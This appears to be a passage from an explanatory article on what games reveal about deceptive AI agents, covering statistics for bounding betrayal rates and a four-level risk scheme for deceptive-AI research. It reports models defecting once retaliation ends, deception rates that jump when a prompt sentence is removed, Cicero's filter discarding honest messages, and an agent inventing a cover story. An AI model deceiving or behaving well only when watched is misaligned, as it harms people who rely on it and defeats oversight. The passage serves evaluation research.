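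A model may also behave well only while behaving badly has consequences. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and stayed above 54 per cent through the ninth. In the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate, it never cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, a difference that someone who observed only the first nine rounds would have missed.

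Even a perfect record leaves room for betrayal. Suppose an agent breaks each promise with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it keeps 300 promises in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with a perfect record at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

An agent that breaks 1 per cent of its promises would have about a 5 per cent chance of keeping all 300. Over a million promises, it could break 10,000. Dividing 3 by the number of promises, if all were kept, gives a rough upper limit on the rate of betrayal, so lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 promises without a betrayal.

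Promises in a game are rarely independent. If the 300 promises come from ten games, and the agent in effect decides once per game whether to betray anyone, the researcher has only ten independent observations. The true rate of betrayal could then be as high as 26 per cent of games.

The calculation also holds only under the test's conditions. When the other players knew that someone had the secret, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived no one in 49 games, which puts its rate of deception under those conditions at no more than about 6 per cent. Without the sentence in the prompt that told them this, its rate was 90 per cent. Similarly, keeping 300 minor promises does not show what an agent would do when breaking one would win it the game. Kramár and colleagues' learned deviator, for example, kept its contracts until breaking one was to its advantage.

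### What games can establish

Games are much better at showing what an agent can do than whether it is aligned. In Blood on the Clocktower, GPT-6 Astra invented a cover story, coordinated it with a teammate and won, which shows that it can deceive other AI agents in this way. Failure is weaker evidence that an agent lacks an ability, because the agent might succeed with a different prompt or more time to reason.

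Games can also reveal a gap between the honesty that developers want and the objective their system pursues. In Diplomacy, for example, Cicero's value filter removed honest messages that would have lowered its expected score. Researchers could identify this conflict without knowing whether Cicero would deceive anyone outside the game.

Finally, an experiment can show when trust is misplaced, because it can record both how a partner behaves and how far others trust it. People in one trust game at first avoided bots that would have returned more than human partners. AI agents made similar mistakes in the four-room game. When the informed player named the death room, at least one other player still entered it in 81 per cent of games. Across all games with honest informed players, the players who openly doubted the warning entered the death room 44 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent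 for those who did not.

How well such findings apply to other people depends on who took part. Cicero's opponents in the league were hobbyists who knew that Diplomacy players lie, and other studies used students or paid volunteers with little to lose. A bank's customers might be easier to fool because they don't expect deception, or harder because their savings are at stake.

### Grading research on deceptive agents

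Research on agents that deceive in games can be risky even if the agents themselves never leave the game, because someone else might reuse the methods. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, propose four levels of risk, modelled on the safety levels for biology laboratories. Evaluators score a project from 1 to 4 on five dimensions:

- how many ethical principles its misuse could compromise
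- how severe the harm could be
- how hard the harm would be to undo
- how many people it could affect
- how vulnerable those people are

The highest score sets the level, so a project with four 1s and a 3 is at level 3. Level 1 requires standard safeguards such as ethics approval and documentation. Level 2 adds access controls and limits on what researchers publish about their methods. At level 3, researchers must develop ways to detect and counter the deception while they develop the deceptive system. Level 4 also requires them to notify a regulator and commission outside security audits.

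Starace and colleagues place an agent that bluffs in Liar's Poker at level 1, because its method depends on the game's fixed set of bids. Cicero scores 2 on every dimension. Its opponents risked little more than losing a game, but scammers could adapt its method of writing messages from a hidden plan. Starace and colleagues also consider it deceptive that Cicero did not tell 82 players it was an AI. They assign level 4 to a system that drafted amendments to real bills in the US Congress and disguised which company would benefit.

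The account of Cicero wrongly says that the developers trained the dialogue model on a truthful subset of games. The model also learned from lies. This mistake probably doesn't affect the grade, which depends on what the system could enable, not on whether Cicero was aligned.

A more serious weakness is that the scheme applies only to research that meets its definition of deception. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme would not have flagged Cicero in advance, because the developers neither intended nor expected Cicero to deceive. General language models that deceive without being told to, like those in the four-room game, could also go unflagged until someone tests them.
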